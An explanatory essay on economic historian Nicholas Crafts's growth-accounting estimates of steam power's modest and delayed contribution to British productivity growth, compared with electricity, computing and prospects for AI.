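# Nicholas Crafts and the steam engine as a precedent for AI's contribution to economic growth

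## Who Crafts was and how growth accounting works

Nicholas Crafts (1949–2023) was a British economic historian who measured how fast Britain's economy grew during the industrial revolution and how much of that growth came from particular technologies. In 2004 he estimated steam power's contribution to growth and found that it was close to zero before 1830 and modest even at its peak. In 2021 he compared steam with electricity and computing to ask how soon artificial intelligence (AI) might raise productivity, and he expected a shorter delay than with steam. Both studies rely on growth accounting, which splits measured growth into a part credited to more capital, a part credited to more labour, and a remainder.

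Crafts made his name by arguing that Britain's economy grew more slowly during the industrial revolution than historians had believed. In his 1985 book *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, he wrote that earlier writers had exaggerated the growth of industrial production, and therefore of national output. Four of his colleagues point out in the Economic History Society's *A tribute* (2023) that slower growth means Britain must already have been fairly rich in 1700. Crafts developed the revised view with another economic historian, Knick Harley, and LSE's *In memory of Nick Crafts* (2023) describes their joint work as still influential and much discussed.

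The revision most affects total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs combined. TFP rises when a country gets more out of the same workers and machines. Crafts compared the old and new figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). The older estimates, from Charles Feinstein in 1981, showed TFP growth jumping from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% in 1800–30, then falling to 0.8%. Crafts's own figures showed a slow acceleration instead, from 0.3% a year in 1780–1831 to 0.75% in 1831–73.

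Most of the difference came from the output series. Feinstein had relied on older national income estimates, and Crafts and Woltjer (2021) explain two faults in them in *Growth accounting in economic history*. The price index behind them was poorly suited to converting money values into real ones, and early measures of industrial output gave far too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing industry. Crafts and Woltjer also compared the rival estimates using the same years and weights. For 1800–30, the older data give output growth of 2.7% a year and TFP growth of 1.45%. Crafts's revised data give 1.9% and 0.54%, and the newest data give 1.6% and 0.37%, so later research has lowered both estimates further.

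Estimates of TFP growth can also be checked without output data. If the country had been getting much more out of its inputs, real wages, profits or rents should have risen to match. Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth used these incomes to calculate TFP growth of about 0.5% a year for 1801–31, an estimate Crafts cites as independent support in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002).

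This left the puzzle of why productivity grew so slowly in the decades of the steam engine and the spinning mule. Part of the answer is that the inventions affected only some of the economy. According to figures that Crafts and Woltjer report, TFP grew by 1.2% a year in the modernised industries over 1780–1860 and by 0.3% everywhere else. The modernised industries made up only 29% of the economy, so the average was about 0.5%.

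### General-purpose technologies and the Solow paradox

A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Standard examples include steam, electricity, and information and communications technology (ICT), meaning computers, software and telecoms equipment.

Much of the interest in how such technologies affect growth comes from a remark by the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in a 1987 book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for decades while American productivity growth stayed weak, and the mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the common explanations. The first was that computers were still a small part of GDP and of the capital stock, so they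 were not "everywhere" in an economic sense.

The paradox also led economists to study earlier technologies. Crafts recounts in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* (2010) that it was an important trigger for models in which a general-purpose technology does little for productivity at first, or even lowers it, and raises it later. The historian Paul David had already argued that electricity was slow to raise productivity. Its main boost to American growth came about forty years after the first commercial generating stations.

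Crafts thought the comparison needed numbers, so in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) he took the method economists were then using to measure ICT's contribution to growth and applied it to steam and electricity. He concluded that the real paradox was that anyone had expected more from computers so soon.

### The basic equation

Growth accounting starts from an assumed relation between a country's output and its inputs. The usual form is

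Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α gives the strength of capital's effect: if α is 0.4, then 1% more capital raises output by 0.4%, and 1% more labour raises it by 0.6%.

Nobody can observe α directly. Economists get round this by assuming competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output. Capital's share of national income then equals α, and labour's share equals the rest. Turning the relation into growth rates and moving TFP to one side gives the basic equation:

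TFP growth = output growth − (capital's income share × growth of capital) − (labour's income share × growth of labour)

In Crafts's figures for 1780–1831, for example, British output grew by 1.7% a year. Capital grew by about 1.5% a year and had a share of 0.4, so it contributed 0.6 percentage points. Labour grew by about 1.33% and had a share of 0.6, so it contributed another 0.8. Together they contributed 1.4 points, and the remaining 0.3 is TFP growth. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, any error in measured output growth produces an equal error in it, which is why better output data changed accounts of the period so much.

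For questions about living standards, labour productivity (output per worker or per hour worked) is the more useful measure. Subtracting labour growth from both sides of the equation gives

labour productivity growth = (capital's income share × growth of capital per worker) + TFP growth

The first term is the contribution of capital deepening, or growth in capital per worker. In Britain from 1780 to 1831, capital per worker grew by less than 0.2% a year, so capital deepening added less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year, and nearly all of that growth came from TFP.

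TFP growth is an imperfect measure of the pace of invention. Solow treated it as one in 1957, when he attributed seven-eighths of the growth in American labour productivity between 1909 and 1949 to technological change, but Crafts and Woltjer warn against doing so. TFP growth also includes the effects of economies of scale, better allocation of workers between industries, and measurement error. It can understate the contribution of invention too, because buying a new technology such as a steam engine counts as investment, so part of the invention's effect on output is attributed to capital.

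### Separating out one technology

That last problem shaped the method Crafts borrowed. In 2000 the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had measured the contribution of ICT to American growth by splitting both terms of the labour productivity equation. They separated ICT capital from all other capital, and they separated TFP growth in the industries that made ICT equipment from TFP growth in the rest of the economy. A technology's contribution is then the sum of two products:

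contribution = (income share of the technology's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (output share of the industry producing it × TFP growth in that industry)

The income share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of the new equipment. The output share is the producing industry's gross output divided by GDP. The first product, which includes the income share, covers the use of the technology. The second, which includes the output share, covers improvements in making it.

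Suppose a new kind of machine, with invented figures for its early years and for a period some decades later:

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of the machines | 1% | 8% |
| Growth of machines per worker, a year | 20% | 10% |
| Capital deepening (points a year) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Output share of the machine-making industry | 0.5% | 4% |
| TFP growth in that industry, a year | 10% | 5% |
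| TFP contribution (points a year) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total contribution (points a year) | 0.25 | 1.00 |

In the early years, the number of machines per worker grows by 20% a year, which means it rises sixfold in a decade, and the factories making them become more productive at a rate few industries ever reach. Yet the machines add only a quarter of a percentage point a year to economic growth. Later, both growth rates have halved, but the contribution is four times as large because the machines have become a substantial part of what the country owns and produces.

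A quarter of a percentage point is also hard to detect, since it is less than a third of the amount by which Crafts's revision changed estimated output growth for 1800–30. A technology can visibly transform one trade after another while the national growth figures barely move, even if those figures count all of its gains.

The early history of computers was similar. Between 1974 and 1990, ICT capital earned 3.3% of income in American business outside farming, and the industry producing it accounted for 1.4% of output. The stock of ICT capital and the TFP of its producers were both growing at double-digit rates, but Crafts concluded in his 2002 paper that the small shares limited ICT's early impact.

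### Social saving and spillovers

The second product in the formula requires a figure for TFP growth in the producing industry, which is seldom available for the nineteenth century, so Crafts used an older concept instead, the social saving. The social saving of a technology is the resources saved by producing a given output with the new technology instead of the old. Robert Fogel made the concept famous in 1964 with a study of American railways. He subtracted the price of moving goods by rail from the price of moving them by water, then multiplied the difference by the quantity that the railways carried. He meant the result as an upper limit, since customers would have shipped less at the higher price.

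A fall in real cost is a measure of TFP growth. If a producer pays the same wages and the same return on capital as before, yet can sell at a price 3% lower without losing money, it must be getting about 3% more output from each unit of input. This measure is useful to historians because they have prices for many things whose inputs nobody recorded, including steam power.

A TFP spillover is a productivity gain in other industries for which the technology's suppliers receive no payment. The classic case is the electric motor. Once each machine had its own motor, factory owners could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work and use lighter, single-storey buildings, but the motor makers earned nothing from the better layout. Growth accounting includes such a gain in the TFP growth of the rest of the economy, together with gains from every other cause.

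Economists have no agreed way of separating spillovers from the rest of TFP growth, and the amounts can be large. For American electricity in 1919–29, Crafts and Woltjer report a contribution of 0.14 percentage points a year without spillovers and 0.37 with them. The higher figure draws on a statistical test of whether the industries that adopted electric motors fastest also saw TFP accelerate most. Anyone who leaves spillovers out of an estimate, as Crafts does in his main estimates for steam, has to argue separately that they were small.

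### An accounting share is not a counterfactual

Growth accounting measures how much a technology contributed to the growth that occurred. In the 2004 article, Crafts said that it does not answer the much harder question of "how much faster was productivity growth as a result of ICT", and the same holds for steam. Answering that question requires knowing what would have happened to all other investment if the technology had never appeared.

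Investors who put money into railways could have put it into canals, mills or foreign bonds. To the extent that the new technology drew money away from such uses, which economists call crowding out, the country would have had more of other kinds of capital without it, and the accounting share overstates the difference the technology made. A railway can also have the opposite effect, crowding in, by making a new mine worth digging. Crafts judged that weighing the two effects would take a complex modelling exercise, which he did not attempt. In his 2001 paper, he calls the estimated contribution "gross rather than net".

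Fogel had argued that money not spent on railways would have earned the same normal return elsewhere, so a fair estimate should drop capital deepening and keep only the TFP part. For the invented machine in its later years, this cuts the contribution from 1.00 points a year to 0.20. The full figure corresponds to the other extreme, in which none of the money would have been invested elsewhere.

Crafts suspected that most economists would place the truth somewhere between the two figures. Investment on the scale of the railways could hardly have gone into other projects without lowering the return on some of them, which counts against Fogel. In Fogel's favour, new equipment often replaces older equipment before it wears out, and the country would have kept that older equipment without the invention. Neither figure includes spillovers, and if these were large enough, the loss from doing without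 the machine could exceed the full 1.00.

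## What growth accounting found about steam

Crafts published his estimates for steam in the *Economic Journal* in April 2004. He applied Oliner and Sichel's method separately to stationary steam engines (those fixed in a mine or factory), railways and steamships. Other historians had measured the social saving of engines and railways, but nobody had tracked steam's effect on British growth over the whole period from 1760 to 1910.

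### Horsepower and its cost

The horsepower figures come from a 1979 thesis by J. W. Kanefsky. The evidence is thin for the years between 1800, when James Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when official factory returns began, and again after 1870, when the returns ceased. Crafts still accepted the overall picture as broadly accurate. His cost figures are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester, and include fuel, labour, depreciation and interest.

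| | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | 1907–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam horsepower | 5,000 | 35,000 | 165,000 | 2,060,000 | 9,659,000 |
| Water horsepower | 70,000 | 120,000 | 165,000 | 230,000 | 178,000 |
| Wind horsepower | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Annual cost of one steam horsepower (£) | 33.5 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The last column shows horsepower for 1907 and cost for 1910. The 1760 cost is for a pumping engine at a mine, because no mill ran on steam yet.

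Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services outside transport used hardly any. The cost of a horsepower to a mill owner was the same in 1830 as in 1800, then fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

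### From horsepower to growth rates

For stationary engines in 1870–1910, Crafts first calculated the contribution of capital deepening. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. He estimated the engines' share of income at 2.2% by valuing them at their capital cost and comparing that value with the national capital stock. Multiplying 3.9% by 0.022 gives a contribution to growth of 0.09 percentage points a year.

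Crafts used the social saving to estimate steam's TFP contribution. In 1900 prices, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, or 1.7% a year, which he took as the rate of TFP growth in supplying steam power. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower in 1907, so the saving of £3.9 on each came to £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, this adds 0.05 percentage points a year to growth and brings the total contribution of steam engines to 0.14 points. The method overstates steam's contribution because it applies the full saving to all the horsepower of 1907, and industry would have bought much less at the 1870 price.

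Crafts could use the standard formula for railways because Gary Hawke and James Foreman-Peck had already estimated the industry's TFP growth. In 1850–70, railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and railway profits were 2.1% of GDP, so capital deepening contributed 0.12 percentage points a year. Railway TFP grew by 3.5% a year and the industry's receipts were 4.0% of GDP, so TFP growth contributed another 0.14 points. The total of 0.26 points a year was the largest contribution from any branch of steam in any period.

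In 1830–50, railway capital per worker had grown far faster, by 22.8% a year, as companies built the main lines from almost nothing. But profits were then only 0.6% of GDP, so the total contribution to growth was 0.16 points. After 1870, receipts rose to 6.0% of GDP, but capital per worker barely grew and the contribution fell to 0.07 points. Railways therefore contributed most in 1850–70, when they were already large and still expanding quickly.

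These are the published contributions to annual growth in British labour productivity, in percentage points:

| | Engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Crafts made no estimate for steamships before 1850, when the whole fleet was worth only £2.4 million. His totals for the last two periods were lower in his May 2003 working paper, at 0.38 and 0.21, because he had not yet included steamships.

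The figure for 1800–30 depends on an assumption. The cash cost of steam power in Lancashire stayed flat while prices in general fell, so its real cost rose. Taken at face value, this implies that TFP fell by about 0.6% a year. Crafts thought that unlikely, so he assumed that TFP in Lancashire did not change and counted only the improvements that engineers made in Cornwall, which were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year by the early 1830s. Those improvements add 0.001 percentage points a year to national growth. Steam engines were such a small part of the economy that a more optimistic assumption would have changed the figure little.

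Added up over the 150 years, the contributions come to about 26 percentage points, and some four-fifths of that came after 1850.

### Why the gains came so late

Early steam engines used coal inefficiently. Thomas Newcomen's engines, which preceded Watt's, needed about 30 lb of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine reduced this to 12.5 lb, high-pressure engines to 5 lb by the mid-nineteenth century, and very high-pressure engines to 2 lb by the early twentieth.

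Watt's engines worked at low pressure. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, were using higher pressures in the tin mines in the early 1800s, but Cornish engines accounted for only 5–10% of Britain's steam horsepower. Lancashire mill owners had less reason to adopt them because their coal was much cheaper, the new engines had higher fixed costs, and mills needed dependable power. High pressure became profitable in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler, the Lancashire boiler, in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why they saved fuel. The highest pressures in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

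Water power remained a cost-effective alternative to steam for many purposes, and Britain had more water horsepower in 1870 than in 1830. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s, and it overtook water in total horsepower in the 1860s.

Fuel held back steamships even more, because a ship has to carry its own coal, which left less room for cargo on longer voyages. Ships crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam from 1838, but their engines burned 10 lb of coal per horsepower-hour. Commercial steamships became practical only when higher steam pressure halved that rate in the early 1850s. In 1870 a steamer could still make money only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, with more efficient engines and lighter steel hulls, steamers could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East and California.

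This makes steam's delay different in kind from electricity's, where factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before the motor paid off fully. Crafts (2003) wrote in *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* that the long wait for steam "probably did not result from difficulties of reorganization", and blamed the high cost of early steam power instead. On this account, most British firms before 1840 were right not to buy an engine.

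### Steam compared with computing

Crafts compared these figures with Oliner and Sichel's updated estimates for American business outside farming. ICT contributed 0.68 points a year in 1974–90, the period of the Solow paradox, and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Steam contributed 0.41 points a year in its best period, less than ICT did in either of these. The result also holds for Britain, where ICT contributed 0.57 points a year in 1990–95 and 0.97 in 1995–2000.

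American ICT contributed more to growth in 1974–90 than steam did in 1850–70 because its capital and productivity grew faster. Their income shares were similar, at 3.3% for ICT and 3.5% for engines, railways and steamships combined. Dividing the contributions by the income shares shows that ICT capital per worker was growing by about 12% a year, against less than 6% for steam. The difference in TFP growth was even larger, at about 19% a year in the industries making ICT equipment and 3.5% on the railways.

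Steam power also became cheaper much more slowly than computing did. Crafts noted in 2010 that the cost of steam power fell by about seven-eighths between 1760 and 1910, which works out at 1.4% a year. The cost of computing fell by about 50% a year between 1950 and 2005.

Part of this contrast comes from how statisticians measure computers. American statisticians use hedonic price indexes, which adjust for quality. If a new computer costs the same as last year's model but runs twice as fast, the index falls sharply and the measured quantity of computing rises. Nobody has built such an index for steam engines. Horsepower is a partial substitute, especially from 1850, when Crafts's figures switch from nominal horsepower, a conventional rating, to indicated horsepower, which reflects the power an engine actually produced.

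To estimate how much hedonic prices mattered, Crafts compared American price indexes with British ones, which statisticians still compiled by traditional methods. Computer prices fell faster in the American index, by 7.3 percentage points a year in 1979–89 and 8.8 in 1989–94. He estimated that hedonic prices raised ICT's capital-deepening contribution by a little less than 0.1 points a year, and its TFP contribution by a similar amount. Without them, ICT's total contribution for 1974–90 would be about 0.5 points a year, which still exceeds steam's peak, but by roughly 0.1 points instead of 0.27. Crafts's description of steam's impact as "much smaller" is therefore fair only in comparison with ICT's impact in the late 1990s.

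ICT's early lead over steam is also narrow by Fogel's stricter standard, which leaves out capital deepening. TFP growth in making ICT equipment contributed 0.27 percentage points a year in 1974–90, compared with 0.21 points from TFP growth in the three branches of steam in 1850–70. Steam's delay is also longer by this standard, since its TFP contribution was still only 0.04 points a year in 1830–50.

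ICT may also be an unusually high standard to judge steam by. American electricity contributed less in the 1920s, its strongest decade, than steam did at its peak, even though the electricity figure includes spillovers and the steam figure does not. Crafts and Woltjer report newer estimates for American ICT of 0.77 percentage points a year in 1974–95, 1.50 in 1995–2004 and 0.64 in 2004–12. The computing boom faded within a decade, but even afterwards ICT contributed more each year than steam ever had.

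Steam's annual contribution to productivity growth was small, but it continued for many decades. In 2004 Crafts thought it too early to say whether steam or information and communications technology (ICT) would contribute more in total. In 2010 he estimated that ICT had raised labour productivity by about as much by 2006 as steam had between 1760 and 1910.

### Steam's share of British productivity growth

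Steam's peak contribution of 0.41 points looks larger beside the slow growth of the Victorian economy. In the growth accounts that Crafts used in 2003, British labour productivity grew by 1.2% a year in 1831–73, so steam at its peak accounted for roughly a third of the growth. American labour productivity grew by 1.36% a year in 1974–90, and ICT contributed half of that, or 0.68 points. By 1996–2001 ICT's share was nearly three-quarters.

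This calculation is rough because the periods do not match exactly. The 1.2% average includes the 1830s and 1840s, when steam contributed half as much as it did later. For 1830–70 as a whole, Crafts and Woltjer put steam's contribution at 0.30 points, a quarter of the growth in almost the same years. The American figures also cover only business outside farming, while the British ones cover the whole economy.

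Later data lower steam's share a little. Crafts (2019) revised the growth accounts in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* and found that output per hour grew by 1.11% a year in 1830–56 and by 2.06% in 1856–73. Combining the two rates to fit 1850–70 gives about 1.8% a year, and steam's 0.41 points are between a fifth and a quarter of that. The new rate for 1856–73 is higher mainly because it measures output per hour instead of per worker, and total hours grew more slowly than employment in those years. The older figures are the closer match because Crafts measured steam capital per worker, but steam's share is below ICT's half with either set.

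Steam also helps to explain why growth picked up. Labour productivity growth rose from 0.4% a year in 1780–1831 to 1.2% in 1831–73, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. Over roughly the same periods, steam's contribution rose from 0.01 points to 0.30, which accounts for more than a third of the increase. Crafts concluded that steam explained the mid-century acceleration "at least partly", but that accounts of nineteenth-century growth should not centre on it, since its impact was never "large enough to dominate".

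### Technology as a whole

Although steam's early contribution was small, Crafts concluded in a companion article in the *Journal of Economic History*, also published in 2004, that technological change "accounted entirely" for the acceleration in labour productivity growth during the industrial revolution.

In the 2002 draft of that article, Crafts counted cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways as the modernised industries. Their capital rose from £36 million in 1780 to £458 million in 1860, at constant prices. Divided by the number of workers in the whole economy, this capital grew about 2% a year. With an income share of 5.9%, it contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. TFP growth in these industries contributed another 0.34, for a total of 0.46. Labour productivity growth after 1780 was a little under 0.5 points a year faster than in 1700–80,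 so the contribution of the modernised industries alone roughly equals the whole acceleration.

In a broader calculation, Crafts attributed to technology 87% of British labour productivity growth in 1780–1860, or 0.68 of the 0.78 percentage points a year. The 0.68 is the sum of all TFP growth in the economy (0.56 points) and capital deepening in the modernised industries (0.12 points). This figure is less secure than the claim about the acceleration because it credits technology with all TFP growth, whatever the source. The claim about the acceleration relies on that assumption only for the modernised industries.

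Steam's contribution to growth was modest. The published figures for engines, railways and steamships together average about 0.11 percentage points a year over 1780–1860, with most of the contribution coming after 1830. Efficiency gains in cotton textiles added slightly more, about 0.13 points a year, or 26% of the economy's TFP growth over the same period, according to Crafts and Woltjer.

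## What other evidence on steam adds or changes

Crafts's totals for steam leave out spillovers to other industries. He argued that these were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards.

### Spillovers before 1850

For the early period, Crafts relied on two historians who had looked for such gains and found few. Textiles were the most likely place for steam power to have prompted inventions in other industries. But G. N. von Tunzelmann pointed out in a 1978 book on steam and British industrialisation that inventors had originally developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. Hawke found in his 1970 study of the railways that they had little effect on where firms located. Birmingham and Manchester had already become large industrial centres with the help of canals.

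Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001), in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, accept that von Tunzelmann may be right about the years before 1850. They caution that he mainly asked how the cost of power affected the adoption of machines such as the power loom, and gave less weight to steady motion, reliable supply and the freedom to build a factory away from a river.

TFP in the whole economy grew by 0.3% a year in 1780–1831, and improvements in steam engines directly contributed almost none of that. Spillovers from steam could in principle have contributed nearly all of it, which would be many times the 0.02 percentage points that Crafts credits to steam in 1800–30. But much of the growth came from cotton, where the new machines did not originate with steam.

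### The Corliss engine and the growth of cities

The best evidence of later spillovers comes from the United States. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg studied the engine that George Corliss introduced in the late 1840s, which used less fuel than its rivals and kept a steady speed when the load changed. Water power had confined factories to suitable rivers, often far from workers and customers. An engine good enough to replace water power let owners build in towns, where firms gain from being near one another.

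In 1869 Corliss petitioned Congress to extend his patents and attached a list of his customers. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg combined this list with records of more than 4,000 water-power sites and census data for 242 counties in the north-eastern United States. Counties with more people in 1850 later acquired more Corliss engines, but they did not have more watermills. After 1870, population grew 0.5 to 1 percentage points a year faster in the seven counties with ten or more Corliss-powered plants than in counties with none.

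The engines may have gone to places that would have grown anyway. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg allowed for each county's earlier growth and repeated the test using only the number of engines that conditions in 1850 would have predicted. The estimated effect stayed about the same size but became less precise. A harder problem for anyone using the study to add to Crafts's figures is that it measures population rather than productivity. Some of the growth of the steam-powered towns came from people leaving the countryside, and the study does not measure how much more they produced after moving. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg also looked for cases in which the engine had prompted inventions in the industries using it, but they admit they found no "smoking gun".

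Britain's first Corliss engine dates from 1861, so any similar gains there came late. Crafts thought steamships might have had a comparable effect by making it cheaper for countries to specialise and trade. He concluded that counting spillovers would very probably strengthen his finding that steam's main impact came after 1850.

His finding that the impact was modest is less secure. Economy-wide TFP grew by 0.75% a year in 1831–73. The three branches of steam directly contributed 0.21 points a year in 1850–70, which leaves roughly 0.54 points from all other sources, including any spillovers from steam. If half of that remainder were due to steam, its peak contribution would rise from 0.41 points to 0.68, the same as ICT's in 1974–90. Crafts did not estimate how much of the remainder was due to steam. The ICT figure also omits spillovers, which he noted may be substantial, based on studies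 of individual firms. Including spillovers for both technologies could therefore widen the gap or close it.

### Time saved by railway passengers

Railways also saved people time, most of which GDP does not record. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, estimated the value of this time for England and Wales from timetables and passenger returns. He assumed that first- and second-class passengers would otherwise have gone by coach, and that third-class passengers would have walked. He valued working time at the wage and leisure at half the wage, but all time saved from walking at the full wage.

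| | 1865 | 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved (millions) | 485 | 5,048 |
| Value of time saved (% of GDP) | 2.4 | 10 |
| Savings on fares (% of GDP) | 2.6 | 4 |
| Total social saving (% of GDP) | 5 | 14 |
| Gain after allowing for trips people would not have made (% of GDP) | 2.9 | 6 |

Leunig cut Hawke's estimate of the fare savings for 1865 from £47.7 million to £16.7 million. Hawke had assumed that hiring a private carriage cost two shillings a mile per passenger, but that was the price of the whole carriage, which could hold three or four people. He had also assumed that third-class passengers would otherwise have paid coach fares, which most of them could never have afforded. Compared with walking, the train cost them an extra £4.6 million but saved them time worth £10.6 million.

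Time and fare savings each add about 0.07 percentage points a year when spread over 1830–65. The fare savings overlap with the railway TFP growth that Crafts had already counted, so adding them to his total would count some of the gain twice. The time savings are mostly new, but they belong in his estimate only where people travelled during paid hours. Leunig's work therefore adds little to the railways' contribution to measured productivity, but it increases their contribution to welfare and places more of it at the end of the century. Between 1865 and 1912 the value of time saved rose by about 0.16% of GDP a year, more than twice the earlier rate, while the railway contribution in Crafts's accounts was falling to 0.07 percentage points. The 0.16% figure is more inflated than the earlier one, because many people who took cheap trains in 1912 would have stayed at home rather than walk.

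Leunig attributes the railways' late gains to mass travel. Until about 1870, railway companies mainly sold a faster version of coach travel to people who could afford it. After that, they set out to fill long trains with third-class passengers. He leaves open whether early locomotives were too weak to pull such trains or managers were slow to see the market. If managers were slow, the railways' delay partly resembled electricity's, a possibility that Crafts's explanation for steam does not allow for.

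### Why mills kept their water wheels

Crafts attributed steam's slow spread to its expense. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, tested how much the cost of switching added to the delay. They digitised the roughly 80,000 surviving census returns of American flour and lumber mills for 1850 to 1880 and traced individual mills from one census to the next. At the start of the period, 29% of newly opened mills used steam, compared with 8% of surviving mills that had previously used water. New mills remained about four times as likely to use steam in later decades.

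Steam drove the same machinery as water to make the same flour and planks, so mill owners had little to reorganise. They held back because they had already spent money on dams and ponds, which they could not resell. Hornbeck and colleagues estimated that switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, and that about nine-tenths of this was lost investment in water power.

This obstacle persisted even though only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Owners of small new mills kept choosing water because it was cheaper to install, and those whose mills later grew large enough to benefit from steam faced the same loss. In a simulation, steam reaches 30% of mills in 1854 if switching costs nothing and in 1877 if switching is impossible. Actual adoption ran roughly halfway between the two.

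This evidence doesn't change the size of Crafts's estimate, because he counted the horsepower that firms actually installed. The main cause is also the same as in his account, since the falling price of engines drives the whole transition in the model. The evidence adds that steam could spread slowly even after it became the better choice for a new mill. British owners of water wheels faced the same kind of loss, though the 23-year range applies only to the American mills.

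The model also includes a local spillover, in which mills using steam become more productive as more of their neighbours adopt it. Without this effect, the model predicts only half of the extra revenue growth between 1850 and 1880 in counties with poor water power. Adoption as a whole could therefore have been too slow even if each owner's decision was sensible, because owners ignored the benefit to their neighbours. The spillover is inferred from growth that the rest of the model does not explain, so it is weaker evidence than the adoption rates.

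High installation costs were essential to the delay. When Hornbeck and colleagues simulated a new technology that was cheap to install but expensive to run, it came close to its long-run share of firms within a year. A technology that was expensive to install but cheap to run took 16 years, even though both eventually reached the same share. They give cloud computing and large language models as recent examples of technologies that small firms can adopt without a large fixed investment.

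### The late Victorian slowdown

If steam drove British growth, growth should have weakened as the gains from steam ran out. In 1952 the economists E. H. Phelps-Brown and S. J. Handfield-Jones argued that this happened at the end of the nineteenth century, with productivity growth falling sharply between the age of steam and the age of electricity. Theorists of general-purpose technologies later used the episode as an example of a slowdown between one such technology and the next.

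Crafts and Mills (2004), in *Was nineteenth century British growth steam-powered?*, tested the claim in industry, where stationary engines were used. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911, but steam's contribution to industrial labour productivity growth rose from 0.41 percentage points a year in 1850–70 to 0.51 in 1870–1910, so steam cannot explain the slowdown. Its contribution rose because factories were still installing engines rapidly and, as the stock of engines became larger, each year's growth in that stock added more to productivity growth.

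Crafts and Mills (2019) returned to the question with better data in *The Pre-1914 UK Productivity Slowdown*. They used annual figures for hours worked and fitted a smooth trend to output per hour, so that they would not mistake booms and slumps for lasting changes. Trend growth peaked at 2.15% a year in 1869, fell to 0.84% by 1890, and then slipped slightly to 0.75% by 1913. Most of the slowdown therefore came in the 1870s and 1880s, just after steam's best period, which makes the old explanation more tempting.

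Crafts and Mills still rejected the idea that the fading of steam caused the slowdown. Steam's contribution to growth in the economy as a whole fell by only 0.1 percentage points a year after 1870, while average growth in output per hour fell by 0.88 points between 1856–73 and 1873–99, about nine times as much. Their figures by industry, which measure output per worker, show that farming and mining accounted for almost 95% of the slowdown, and the fading of steam does not explain the weakness of either.

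### Could growth have continued without coal and steam?

The strongest opposing view is that steam's share of growth is the wrong thing to measure. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that economies before coal got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder and firewood, so the supply of land limited what they could produce. Coal removed that limit, and the steam engine turned coal's heat into motion. *Stationary Steam Power in the United Kingdom* quotes Wrigley calling the engine "arguably the single most important technical advance" of the period, and contrasts this with the small social savings economists have calculated.

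*The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2012) puts a similar idea into a growth model and fits it to 200 years of Swedish data. It finds that extra capital and labour are a poor substitute for energy. Scarce energy therefore limits output however much capital and labour a country has, and the economy settles at a low income. When energy is abundant, growth depends mainly on capital, labour and technology, and energy appears unimportant.

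A simple example shows how an essential input can have a small share. Suppose that

output = 2 ÷ (1/B + 1/E)

where B is a bundle of capital and labour and E is energy. With B and E both at 1, output is 1, and 1% more energy raises it by about 0.5%. If energy rises to 9 while B stays at 1, output is 1.8, and another 1% of energy now adds only about 0.1%. Growth accounting at that point would give energy a weight of 10%. Someone who treated the weight as fixed would expect output to fall by 20% if energy dropped back to 1. It would actually fall by 44%.

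Crafts's estimate is even further from a test of Wrigley's claim because it never compares Britain with and without steam. His social saving for 1870–1910 compares the engines of 1910 with those of 1870. It also doesn't cover all the benefits of coal, much of which was burned to heat homes and furnaces rather than to power engines. By 1907, British steam engines supplied more than forty times as much power as the highest figure for water power in Crafts's table. Owners could not have replaced them with water wheels at anything near the usual price, because the best sites were already in use.

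In 1800, however, water supplied more than three times as much power as steam, so most of the mills then using engines could probably have managed without them. This agrees with Crafts's timing. The one important exception is the many early engines that pumped water out of mines. If deep coal mines would have flooded without them, a few thousand horsepower supported a much larger part of the economy than the engines' cost suggests.

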